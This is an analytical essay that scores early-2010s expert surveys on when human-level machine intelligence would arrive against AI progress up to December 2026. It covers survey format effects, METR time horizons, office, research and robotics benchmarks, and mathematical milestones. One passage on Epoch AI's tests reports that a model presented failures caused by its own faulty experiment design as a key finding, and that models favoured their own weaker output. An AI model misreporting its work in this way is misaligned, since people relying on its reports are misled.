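Müller and Bostrom used only the format that produces earlier dates, in which respondents name years. The 50% date in their survey, 2040, was 27 years away in 2013, and the TOP100 group's 50% date, 2050, was 37 years away. The table shows roughly what these dates might have been if respondents had named probabilities instead.

| Size of the format effect | All respondents (published: 2040) | TOP100 (published: 2050) |
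|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times as many years, as in 2016 | 2051 | 2065 |
| 17 more years, the gap in 2023 | 2057 | 2067 |
| Twice as many years, the ratio in 2023 | 2067 | 2087 |

ESPAI's published dates combine the two formats, so a comparison with them needs a smaller correction. In 2023 the combined 50% point was 24 years ahead, about 1.4 times the 17 years from people who named years. Multiplying the time between the Müller–Bostrom survey and 2040 by that ratio gives 2051. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, state that framing can move estimates by ten to 15 years under a single definition, which agrees with the smallest correction for the whole sample.

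These figures are rough because they assume that an effect measured on other people, in other years and under a stricter definition, also applied in 2012–13. The table's second and third rows use the same data but differ by ten years for the full sample and 20 for TOP100. One row treats the effect as adding a fixed number of years and the other as multiplying the number of years until the predicted date, and nobody knows which is right. Müller and Bostrom also asked for calendar years from a menu with a "never" box, whereas ESPAI asked for a number of years from the present.

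The correction makes surveys easier to compare, but it is no reason to think that the corrected date of 2051 was a better prediction than 2040. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which format is more accurate, so it averaged the two.

### Every task or every occupation

The wording had an even larger effect when ESPAI's question was about jobs instead of tasks. Some respondents estimated when labor would be fully automated, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers. In 2023 the 50% date was 2116, compared with 2047 for HLMI. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

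The two events are nearly the same. If an occupation consists of tasks, a machine that does every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. The two questions mostly went to different people, so hardly anyone had to contradict themselves to produce this result. But the groups were random, so their answers should have agreed on average.

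Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap but mention several possibilities. Respondents may not see an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A doctor's or teacher's job may seem to include something that no list of tasks captures. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before predicting when full automation would arrive, respondents predicted when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

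The missing assumption about disruption is unlikely to explain much of a 69-year gap. If respondents gave HLMI a 75% chance by 2116 assuming science continues, they would have to expect disasters to cut that chance by a third to bring it down to 50%. The sequence of occupations seems a better explanation, since someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably base their date for full automation on that job, while "every task" doesn't bring a particular obstacle to mind.

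Some respondents may also have estimated when machines would replace workers, rather than when machines could replace them, although they were asked to ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues made a similar mistake when they described the full-automation question as requiring economic deployment. The essay on the gap discusses several explanations, finds none completely satisfactory, and suggests that more than one may contribute.

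Another ESPAI question gives a hint about which answer better reflects researchers' views. Grace and colleagues asked people how far their own area of AI had come toward human level since they started working in it, then extrapolated from that rate. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. But this method assumes steady progress, and reaching human level in one area is easier than in all of them.

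Neither later question closely matches the one in the 2012–13 survey. Müller and Bostrom asked about professions, which is similar to the wording that produced the late dates, but "most professions" lets respondents leave out the hardest ones. Their opening question also drew attention to ways of achieving HLMI, while the ESPAI sequence drew attention to jobs that might be hard to automate. If order matters as much as the ESPAI gap suggests, the opening question may have made the 2012–13 dates earlier, though nobody has tested this.

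### Percentages, odds and very small chances

The format of a question about a rare disaster can change the answer by far more than a factor of two. Alongside a forecasting tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public about human extinction by 2100. When asked for percentages, they gave median answers of 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, within the range that the tournament's specialists and superforecasters gave.

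The institute then showed people from the same sample about ten known probabilities, including the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to give their estimates by completing the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the first answers. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, confirmed the figures in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

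The institute changed the examples as well as asking for odds instead of percentages, and the examples may have mattered more, although people often attribute the result to the odds. When the researchers removed the lowest examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest one that remained. Karger suggests that these people may have a poor sense of small probabilities, or that they may have wanted to say the risk was very low and chose whatever number on the form expressed that.

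Percentages can also make a risk seem smaller than it is. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told a journalist she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing human extinction, then put the chance at about 15%. That figure can feel low to someone used to percentages between 5 and 95.

Earlier surveys of the public had similar trouble. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes one whose lowest answer was 1%, labelled "No chance, almost no chance". In two other surveys, a researcher named Greenberg asked the same question of two samples of over 200 online workers and got medians of 1% and 0.00001%. Wording cannot explain that difference. When some people answer around 1% and others close to zero, the median may fall in either cluster, depending on who takes part.

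Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey collected best guesses as percentages, so the same problem could have inflated its estimates. But its respondents were better prepared than the public. Many worked on rare disasters, and they were willing to give estimates well below 1%, with a median of 0.03% for human extinction through nuclear terrorism. Dividing their figure for AI by 600,000 would be a mistake. When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not yet tried the reference examples on experts or superforecasters, so there was no measured correction for a group like this one.

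The 2008 form also fixed the year and asked for a probability. In ESPAI, this format makes events look less likely by a given date. If it has the same effect for disasters as for inventions, it would have lowered the 2008 estimates while the percentage scale raised them. Questions about events with known frequencies could provide better evidence. Karger described an experiment with such questions, such as how often bee stings kill people. In early results from a few hundred participants, some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others.

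Until such work gives a reliable correction, the 2008 respondents' ranking of the disasters deserves more trust than the sizes of their estimates, because all the disasters appeared on the same form. AI's place in that ranking is less secure, because nobody had a record of superintelligent machines to consult like the record of large asteroid strikes that specialists can use.

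## Expected dates for human-level AI, checked against progress to December 2026

The 2012–13 survey is easier to check than the 2008 one because its respondents gave years for human-level AI, and a few of those years have passed. This section uses Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

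### The dates in full

The table gives the answers of the theorists (PT-AI), the researchers pursuing general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek AI association (EETN) and the most cited authors (TOP100).

| Group | Median year for 10% / 50% / 90% | Mean year for 10% / 50% / 90% | Standard deviation of the 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 / 2048 / 2080 | 2043 / 2092 / 2247 | 166 years |
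| AGI | 2022 / 2040 / 2065 | 2033 / 2073 / 2130 | 144 years |
| EETN | 2020 / 2050 / 2093 | 2033 / 2097 / 2292 | 200 years |
| TOP100 | 2024 / 2050 / 2070 | 2034 / 2072 / 2168 | 110 years |
| All | 2022 / 2040 / 2075 | 2036 / 2081 / 2183 | 153 years |

For the whole sample, the means are later than the medians by 14 years at the 10% mark, 41 years at the 50% mark and 108 years at the 90% mark. The menu of years ran from 2012 to 5000, so an answer could fall at most 28 years before the median 50% date of 2040 but up to 2,960 years after it. If ten of the roughly 163 people who gave a 50% date had answered 2500 instead of 2040, the mean would have risen by 28 years and the median would hardly have changed.

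Several respondents, including some of the AGI enthusiasts, must have given dates centuries away, because one extreme answer cannot explain the late means. If even one respondent had picked the year 5000 for the 50% date, the standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around the mean) would have exceeded 220 years, but it was only 153. The AGI group's mean 50% date is a year later than TOP100's, although its median is ten years earlier.

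These figures leave out respondents who ticked "never": 1.2% at the 10% mark, 4.1% (seven people) at the 50% mark and 16.5% (28 people) at the 90% mark. Someone who ticked "never" at 90% did not necessarily think HLMI impossible, since a person who saw an 80% chance of it ever being built would give the same answer. If the seven who ticked "never" at 50% also did so at 90%, as consistency requires, the other 21 thought the probability of HLMI would eventually reach 50% but never 90%.

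### Scoring the 2022 date

Of the three headline dates, only 2022 has passed, and HLMI did not exist that year. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November, could write passable essays and short programs but could not have done the work of most professions. The table shows the Brier scores three forecasters would have received (lower is better).

| Chance given to HLMI by 2022 | Score, given that HLMI did not exist | Score if HLMI had existed |
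|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% (the survey's median forecast) | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A score of 0.01 is very good, but an answer of 0% would have earned a perfect score of 0. Hubert Dreyfus, who refused to fill in the questionnaire, would presumably have given that answer.

The absence of HLMI by the end of 2022 is only weak evidence for the skeptics over the survey. A skeptic who gave HLMI a 0% chance by then was certain of this outcome, while the survey's 10% implied that it was 90% likely, so the evidence favors the skeptic by only 1.1 to one. A reader who had found the two equally credible should now favor the skeptic by 53% to 47%. The evidence against a forecaster who said 50% is somewhat stronger. It favors the survey by 1.8 to one, so a reader who had found those two equally credible should now favor the survey by 64% to 36%.

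All four groups' 10% dates (2020 to 2024) passed without HLMI, but they concern the same event and so count as a single trial. A few individuals made bolder forecasts that will be more informative. For example, the two late TOP100 respondents gave dates for a 90% chance that averaged 2030. If HLMI has not arrived by the end of 2030, a 90% forecast for that year will have a Brier score of 0.81.

### What the survey implied for 2026

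Respondents gave no probability for 2026, but their answers allow an estimate. A straight line from 10% at the end of 2022 to 50% at the end of 2040 rises about 2.2 percentage points a year and reaches about 19% by the end of 2026. The same method gives 19% for the AGI group, 18% for EETN, 15% for PT-AI and 13% for TOP100.

The straight line assumes that HLMI was equally likely to arrive in any year between the two dates. If each year instead had the same chance of success, given no success before it, the estimate is 21%. The straight line also gives 21% if "by 2022" means the start of that year rather than the end. All these estimates treat the medians as one person's forecast, although the respondent who gave the median 10% date may not have given the median 50% date. They also assume, as the survey did, that science continues without major disruption.

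The respondents as a group gave HLMI about a 19% chance of existing by December 2026. If it doesn't exist, their forecast loses those 19 points. Of the remaining 81 points, 31 fall before the end of 2040, so the chance of HLMI by then drops from 50% to 38%, and the date at which the chance reaches 50% moves from 2040 to 2048. This adjustment reflects only the passing of time, so a case for keeping 2040, or for an earlier date, has to rest on what AI systems have become able to do.

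### What would count as HLMI

Whether HLMI exists now depends partly on whether "most professions" means most kinds of profession or the professions that most people hold. Müller and Bostrom did not specify which. Physical work matters under both readings, but it matters more when counting people, because farming, building, driving, cleaning, cooking and nursing employ a large share of the world's workers. A machine that cannot do such jobs is unlikely to cover the professions that most people hold. Counting kinds of profession gives more weight to desk work, which divides into many small specialties, although trades and crafts also divide this way.

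Only 4.1% of respondents ticked robotics as one of the approaches that might contribute most to HLMI, so they may have had mostly desk work in mind. But the definition doesn't exclude manual jobs, so an assessment that ignored those jobs would test an easier forecast than the one the survey asked for.

The definition is also demanding because a single machine has to do the professions in full, rather than help a person with them. It is lenient in other ways. The machine doesn't have to match the leading members of a profession, it can be expensive, and nobody has to employ it.

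### Software and research work

The evidence is best for software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the average time of those who succeed to measure each task's difficulty. It then runs an AI system on each task six times and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. This length is the time the task takes people, and the AI system usually works several times faster.

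Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In November 2026, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The best time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. METR estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. On its coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

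Those people set a higher standard than a typical human would. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On self-contained programming tasks, AI has therefore probably reached the level Müller and Bostrom specified.

But a programmer's job consists of more than self-contained tasks. METR itself gives three reasons why a horizon of eight hours would not mean that AI can automate all jobs:

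- The people it tests are new to each task, like a freelancer on the first day. An employee who knows the project would finish sooner, so eight hours of METR's tasks may equal much less of an employee's normal work.
- Most of its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Horizons in other fields can differ by several orders of magnitude, although METR found similar exponential growth when it looked further afield. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) included self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs.
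- Most jobs involve other people and have no automatic test for success. AI agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring.

Reliability is also a problem. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could not fix this by letting the model try again, because it would still fail on about a third of the tasks.

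The exact horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's working times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

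Equal multiples of the time horizon do not always represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30, so moving from three minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. This affects the earlier part of the trend more than the growth since March 2025, which lies above the flat stretch of the curve.

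METR also tried tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of them useful. When models scored philosophical arguments, they did worse than people. Training by trial and error has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

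Figures from inside AI companies suggest that the gap between test tasks and real work is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with the horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations had predicted. Naam was testing other people's extrapolations, which use an index of benchmark scores to apply METR's trend to newer models. The comparison therefore shows that it is risky to judge a job's difficulty from such a chart, but not that METR measured its own tasks badly.

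In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that employees of their research group, Epoch AI, do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results as they would a colleague's, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The highest-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

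A competent researcher would be expected to catch some of the mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Even with many examples of Epoch's graphic style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart. But it had become good enough at basic charts that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

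In November, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so it is hard to rely on them to check themselves.

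Epoch's test is harder than the 2012–13 definition in one respect, because Epoch's employees are specialists selected for this work. Many typical researchers or designers might also fail the test. The match with a contractor is closer to Müller and Bostrom's definition. But mistaking a fault in one's own experiment for a discovery is a serious failing by any professional standard, so it is doubtful that the models could do a typical researcher's whole job unsupervised.

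### Ordinary office work

Far more people do routine office work than AI research, but there is less evidence of AI's ability to do it. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill out online forms, update customer records and organize a calendar. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of such computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task in the company's simulations. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

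Ten 40-minute tasks would nearly fill a working day. If the model had an independent 72.6% chance of succeeding at each, it would complete all ten only about 4% of the time. Human clerks make mistakes too, and test designers tend to choose difficult tasks, so this probably understates how well the model would do in a real office. Somebody would likely still need to check the work.

Progress has been quick, however. The original OSWorld had 361 simpler tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. According to Epoch AI, the best score on it rose from 24.5% to 72.6% in about a year, while the median forecast in a survey of 421 people was 60%. If scores on OSWorld 2.0 rise as quickly, difficulty with office software will not delay HLMI for long.

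Test designers give less attention to other professions. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and materials science. They deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate, arguing that AI's impact is very uneven across the economy and that a test of the most advanced models should concentrate on the fields where those models matter most. This approach makes sense for ranking models, but it is less helpful for judging whether a machine can do most professions, which depends on all the fields that such a test omits.

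Some well-informed people think AI has reached or nearly reached human level. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was here, the newsletter Latent Space reported. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI at work, called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", according to Mowshowitz (2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

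AI's "jagged" abilities make progress toward HLMI hard to judge, because HLMI depends on breadth and extraordinary ability in one field counts for little. AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026, but mathematics is only one profession and employs few people. Whether the same system could also run a school office or manage a hotel matters more for the 2012–13 forecast.

### Physical work

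Robots are improving but remain the clearest obstacle. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) described a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept for one kind of factory work. If the success rate is per part, a robot handling one part a minute would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift.

General-purpose models are more relevant to the definition of HLMI, which requires one machine that can do many jobs. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, gave such models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That a model built mainly for text and software can do this at all is remarkable, but a 39% failure rate would be too high for a plumber or nurse. Real homes and building sites are also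 less predictable than a simulation.

If one counts the professions that most people hold, HLMI clearly does not exist in December 2026. If one counts kinds of profession instead, HLMI is closer, because AI can do a large part of the work in many desk jobs. It probably still falls short, since even in software and research, where AI is strongest, people have to supply context, choose between options and catch errors. The claim that HLMI exists today is plausible only on a much looser reading, in which doing well on a profession's separate, checkable tasks counts as doing the profession.

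### Is 2040 too early or too late?

If high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) does not yet exist, the respondents' 19% forecast that it would exist by the end of 2026 gets a Brier score of 0.04. Their date of 2040 is still 14 years away, so it cannot be judged yet.

METR's trend gives a rough idea of how much delay those years could allow for. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Starting from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon would reach 2,000 hours in autumn 2028. If real work lags as far behind as Naam's comparison with OpenAI suggests, the true horizon would be only about 50 minutes. Even if it then doubled just once a year, it would reach 2,000 hours in early 2038.

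The slower projection is too rough to be a forecast, because Naam's ratio is for 80% reliability, the 27 hours is for 50%, and the yearly doubling is a cautious guess. A machine that could finish a year-long software project might also still be poor at negotiating with a customer. But the projection shows that machines could improve at desk work far more slowly than METR's tests imply and still become capable of it before 2040.

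Some forecasters expect much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Until that update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given even odds of this happening before 2029. If they are right, such systems would have more than a decade before 2040 to work on robotics and the other missing skills, so 2040 would look like a late estimate for human-level AI.

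Physical work is the main reason to think 2040 might be too early. Data for training robots are harder to collect than text, hardware takes time to design and test, and a mistake can injure someone. A respondent who pictured a machine that could do plumbing and nursing could still reasonably expect it in 2040 or later. Judgment could also be harder to improve than coding, though the models have been getting better at METR's hard-to-score tasks as well.

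Human-level AI now looks more likely to arrive before 2040 than after it. The case for an earlier date is fairly strong for desk professions, where AI already does much of the work and is improving quickly. It is weaker for the professions most people hold, because a simulated robot's 60% success rate is a poor basis for estimating how long the remaining problems will take to solve.

The headline forecast, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, will be hard to grade even in 2040, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. HLMI in 2032 would not refute it either, since respondents had put about 32% on HLMI by then. It will be more revealing to compare the forecast with others, such as that of the TOP100 group, which gave HLMI about a 35% chance by 2040 on the same straight-line method. The TOP100 forecast will score 0.43 if HLMI exists by then, which is worse than the whole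 sample's 0.25, and 0.12 if it doesn't, which is better.

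## The path they expected: methods, milestones and speed after human level

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents how high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be reached, as well as when. HLMI does not exist yet, but 14 years of progress give some idea of whether the respondents were right about the route.

### The methods they picked

Respondents could tick any number of the 17 research approaches on the form. The percentages that Müller and Bostrom published add up to 473%, so the average respondent ticked nearly five.

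| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems (AI with a body) | 34.9% |
| Methods nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
| Other methods already known to someone | 23.7% |
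| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
| No method at all | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
| Bayesian networks | 2.6% |

The three most popular approaches all start from the human mind or brain. Cognitive science studies how people think, and computational neuroscience studies the calculations brains carry out. A cognitive architecture is a program with separate parts for functions such as memory, perception and planning, often arranged according to a theory of the mind.

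Progress came mainly from the next three. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, learned from 1.2 million labeled photographs using two graphics cards made for video games. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a neural network that processes all the words of a passage in parallel, which made it practical to train on enormous amounts of text. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers, about 3,000 times as many as AlexNet. Companies later added training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which led to the systems of 2026.

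More than a third of respondents ticked each of the boxes for neural networks, large datasets and fast hardware, which is a fair result for 2012. But neural networks had existed since the 1950s and became powerful only in combination with the other two. Müller and Bostrom did not report how many people ticked all three boxes. If the choices were unrelated, it would have been about 5% of the sample, or nine people, but it could have been as many as 60.

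Later researchers also attributed much of AI's progress to hardware. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that each of five inputs had been half as large over the previous decade. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, but they also considered researcher effort, training data, funding and better algorithms important. Their estimates varied widely, and so many answered exactly 0% or 100% that some had probably misunderstood the question.

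The effects of hardware and algorithms are easier to separate in chess. Carlini (2026), in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, ran modern chess programs on a 1996 desktop computer and a 1996 program on a modern one. Programs had gained 1,335 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Better programming accounted for 720 of these points and faster hardware for the rest. The split may be different for language models, but the chess result is a reason not to credit hardware alone.

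Müller and Bostrom warned that their list was "an eclectic mix" and that the particular options did not matter much. Several options overlap, so a respondent in 2012 could have counted the future transformer as either a neural network or a method nobody knew yet. Reinforcement learning, the technical name for training by trial and error, was not on the list. It grew partly out of psychologists' studies of how animals learn, so even respondents who chose cognitive science could be considered partly right. The last steps to HLMI may also depend on a different option, such as robotics, which only about seven people chose and which concerns the physical work that machines still do worst.

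Whole brain emulation produced the only significant difference between the groups. In the AGI group 46% ticked it, but none of the 29 TOP100 respondents did. So far TOP100 has been right, as none of the leading AI systems of 2026 is a copy of a brain. The AGI group had just met in Oxford, where the host institute had worked on brain emulation for years, which may partly explain its enthusiasm.

### The 2011 poll

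Two years before the main survey, the same institute had tried out several of these questions on a smaller group. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) reported the results in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, using answers from 35 people, about 41% of those attending the institute's Winter Intelligence conference on 16 January 2011. The form defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can replace people in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. This is a higher standard for desk work than the "most human professions" of 2012–13, but a lower one for manual work because physical skill does not count.

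| Chance of human-level machine intelligence | Earliest answer | Middle half of answers | Median | Latest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2015 | 2020 to 2030 | 2028 | 2080 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2040 to 2080 | 2050 | 3050 |
| 90% | 2050 | 2100 to 2250 | 2150 | 10,000 |

These figures leave out two people who thought it impossible. Another three thought its probability would eventually pass 50% but never reach 90%. The medians are six years later than those of 2012–13 at the 10% mark, ten years later at the 50% mark and 75 years later at the 90% mark, perhaps because of the stricter wording on mental work. None of the three median dates has passed.

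Respondents gave industry, academia and the military similar chances of reaching human-level AI first, with no statistically significant difference. That now seems to overestimate academia and the military, since companies built all the leading systems of 2026. One respondent suggested that a narrow AI project might produce human-level intelligence by accident. Language models have a somewhat similar history, since researchers first built them to predict the next word and then found them useful for much else.

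Respondents were almost evenly divided on how closely the first human-level machine would resemble a brain. Of 32 people, eight expected something very close to biology, such as an emulated brain, 12 expected a design substantially inspired by biology, and 12 expected one as different from a brain as a plane is from a bird. Many gave high probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Professional background made no clear difference to the answers on any of these topics.

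Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results with "a large grain of salt". The sample was small and self-selected, and it included visiting groups whose members probably shared opinions.

Respondents gave their probability that IBM's Watson would beat two *Jeopardy!* champions in a match scheduled for 14 to 16 February, only weeks after the survey. The median was 64.5%, and the answers ranged from 30% to 90%. Watson won, so the median forecast gets a Brier score of 0.13, better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. The most doubtful respondent would score 0.49 and the most confident 0.01.

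The group correctly favored Watson but was rather cautious, since Watson had already done well in a practice match. One respondent mistook the practice match for the real contest and wrote that Watson had already won. Philosophers were the most skeptical, with a median of 50%, and people from general academic fields and business were the least, with 70%, though the groups were so small that this could be due to chance. The result is weak evidence about the group's long-range forecasts. Watson's win was only 1.3 times as likely under the group's forecast as under a 50% forecast, and predicting a quiz match a month ahead takes different knowledge from predicting the technology of 2050.

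### Milestones that were supposed to come five years before

One question in the 2011 poll asked for a milestone that, once reached, would lead the respondent to expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. Of the 24 people whose answers the report lists, two named no milestone and ten named an emulated brain or a machine with the intelligence of an animal, from a mouse to an ape. One person wrote that AI had already passed the milestone, since otherwise nobody would have funded a conference on the subject. That answer implied human-level machine intelligence by 2016, which did not happen.

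Four of the other milestones are specific enough to check against 2026.

**AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones.** On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can stray from a standard estimate. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field.

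The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The main danger with such a proof is that the code may prove a slightly different statement from the one intended. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled this out within a day. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a shared mathematics library where experts had already vetted it, and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was identical. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

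Alpöge and Claude worked together on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge directed the search, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to another where he thought two ideas could combine. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts the months of expert guidance behind this proof with the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

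Together, the two cases are strong evidence that AI has reached the milestone, at least for proving theorems. The Riemann proof shows that AI can contribute decisively to a problem that had defeated the best human mathematicians for 167 years, and the October results show that it often needs very little help. It is less clear that AI equals the best mathematicians at the rest of their job, such as choosing good questions and explaining the answers. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and distilling its ideas will probably take years.

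Few researchers expected this so soon. One ESPAI task was to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. The 2023 respondents' 50% date for this task was no earlier than 2047, their date for ESPAI's stricter version of HLMI. The Riemann hypothesis is a Millennium problem. OpenAI solved another, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

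AI has not reached the milestone of a human-level AI researcher, though it does much of a researcher's work. Epoch AI's tests on its own research tasks found that the best models still needed a person to catch serious errors. Coding has progressed much faster than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey of its expert panel from November and December 2025, in which the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed.

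That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had solved three between them. The experts' forecast was still too low by about five years. But a computer can check the answers to hard programming puzzles, while a researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running, and the models are weaker at that.

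No AI has written **the world's best chess program** either. In November 2026, Carlini called Stockfish the best chess program and put its rating close to 3700. A large community of volunteers wrote it. But AI can now write very strong chess programs. Hogarth (2026), in *Sable 1.6*, presented one that Claude wrote from scratch in about a week under his direction. He estimated its rating at 3200, and a later version was about 190 points stronger. Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom Deep Blue beat in 1997, had a rating just under 2800.

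If the two rating scales were identical, which they aren't quite, Stockfish would score about six of every seven points against the newer version. The techniques were mostly standard, and beating Stockfish would probably require new ideas. Hogarth said that Claude had suggested most of the technical choices, while he set goals, ran the tests and judged whether a gain was real. In *YATT*, a thread on a chess programming forum, Matovic called this collaboration the "Centaur phase" of programming, after the human-computer teams that once played chess.

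**Winning a debate in the style of the Oxford Union.** Speakers in such a debate address an audience, which votes on the motion. In February 2019 IBM's Project Debater lost a public debate of this general kind to Harish Natarajan, a champion debater. Language models have since become far better at argument, and a win today would surprise few people. But no well-known formal contest settles whether AI has reached this milestone, and the respondent did not specify how good the opponent had to be.

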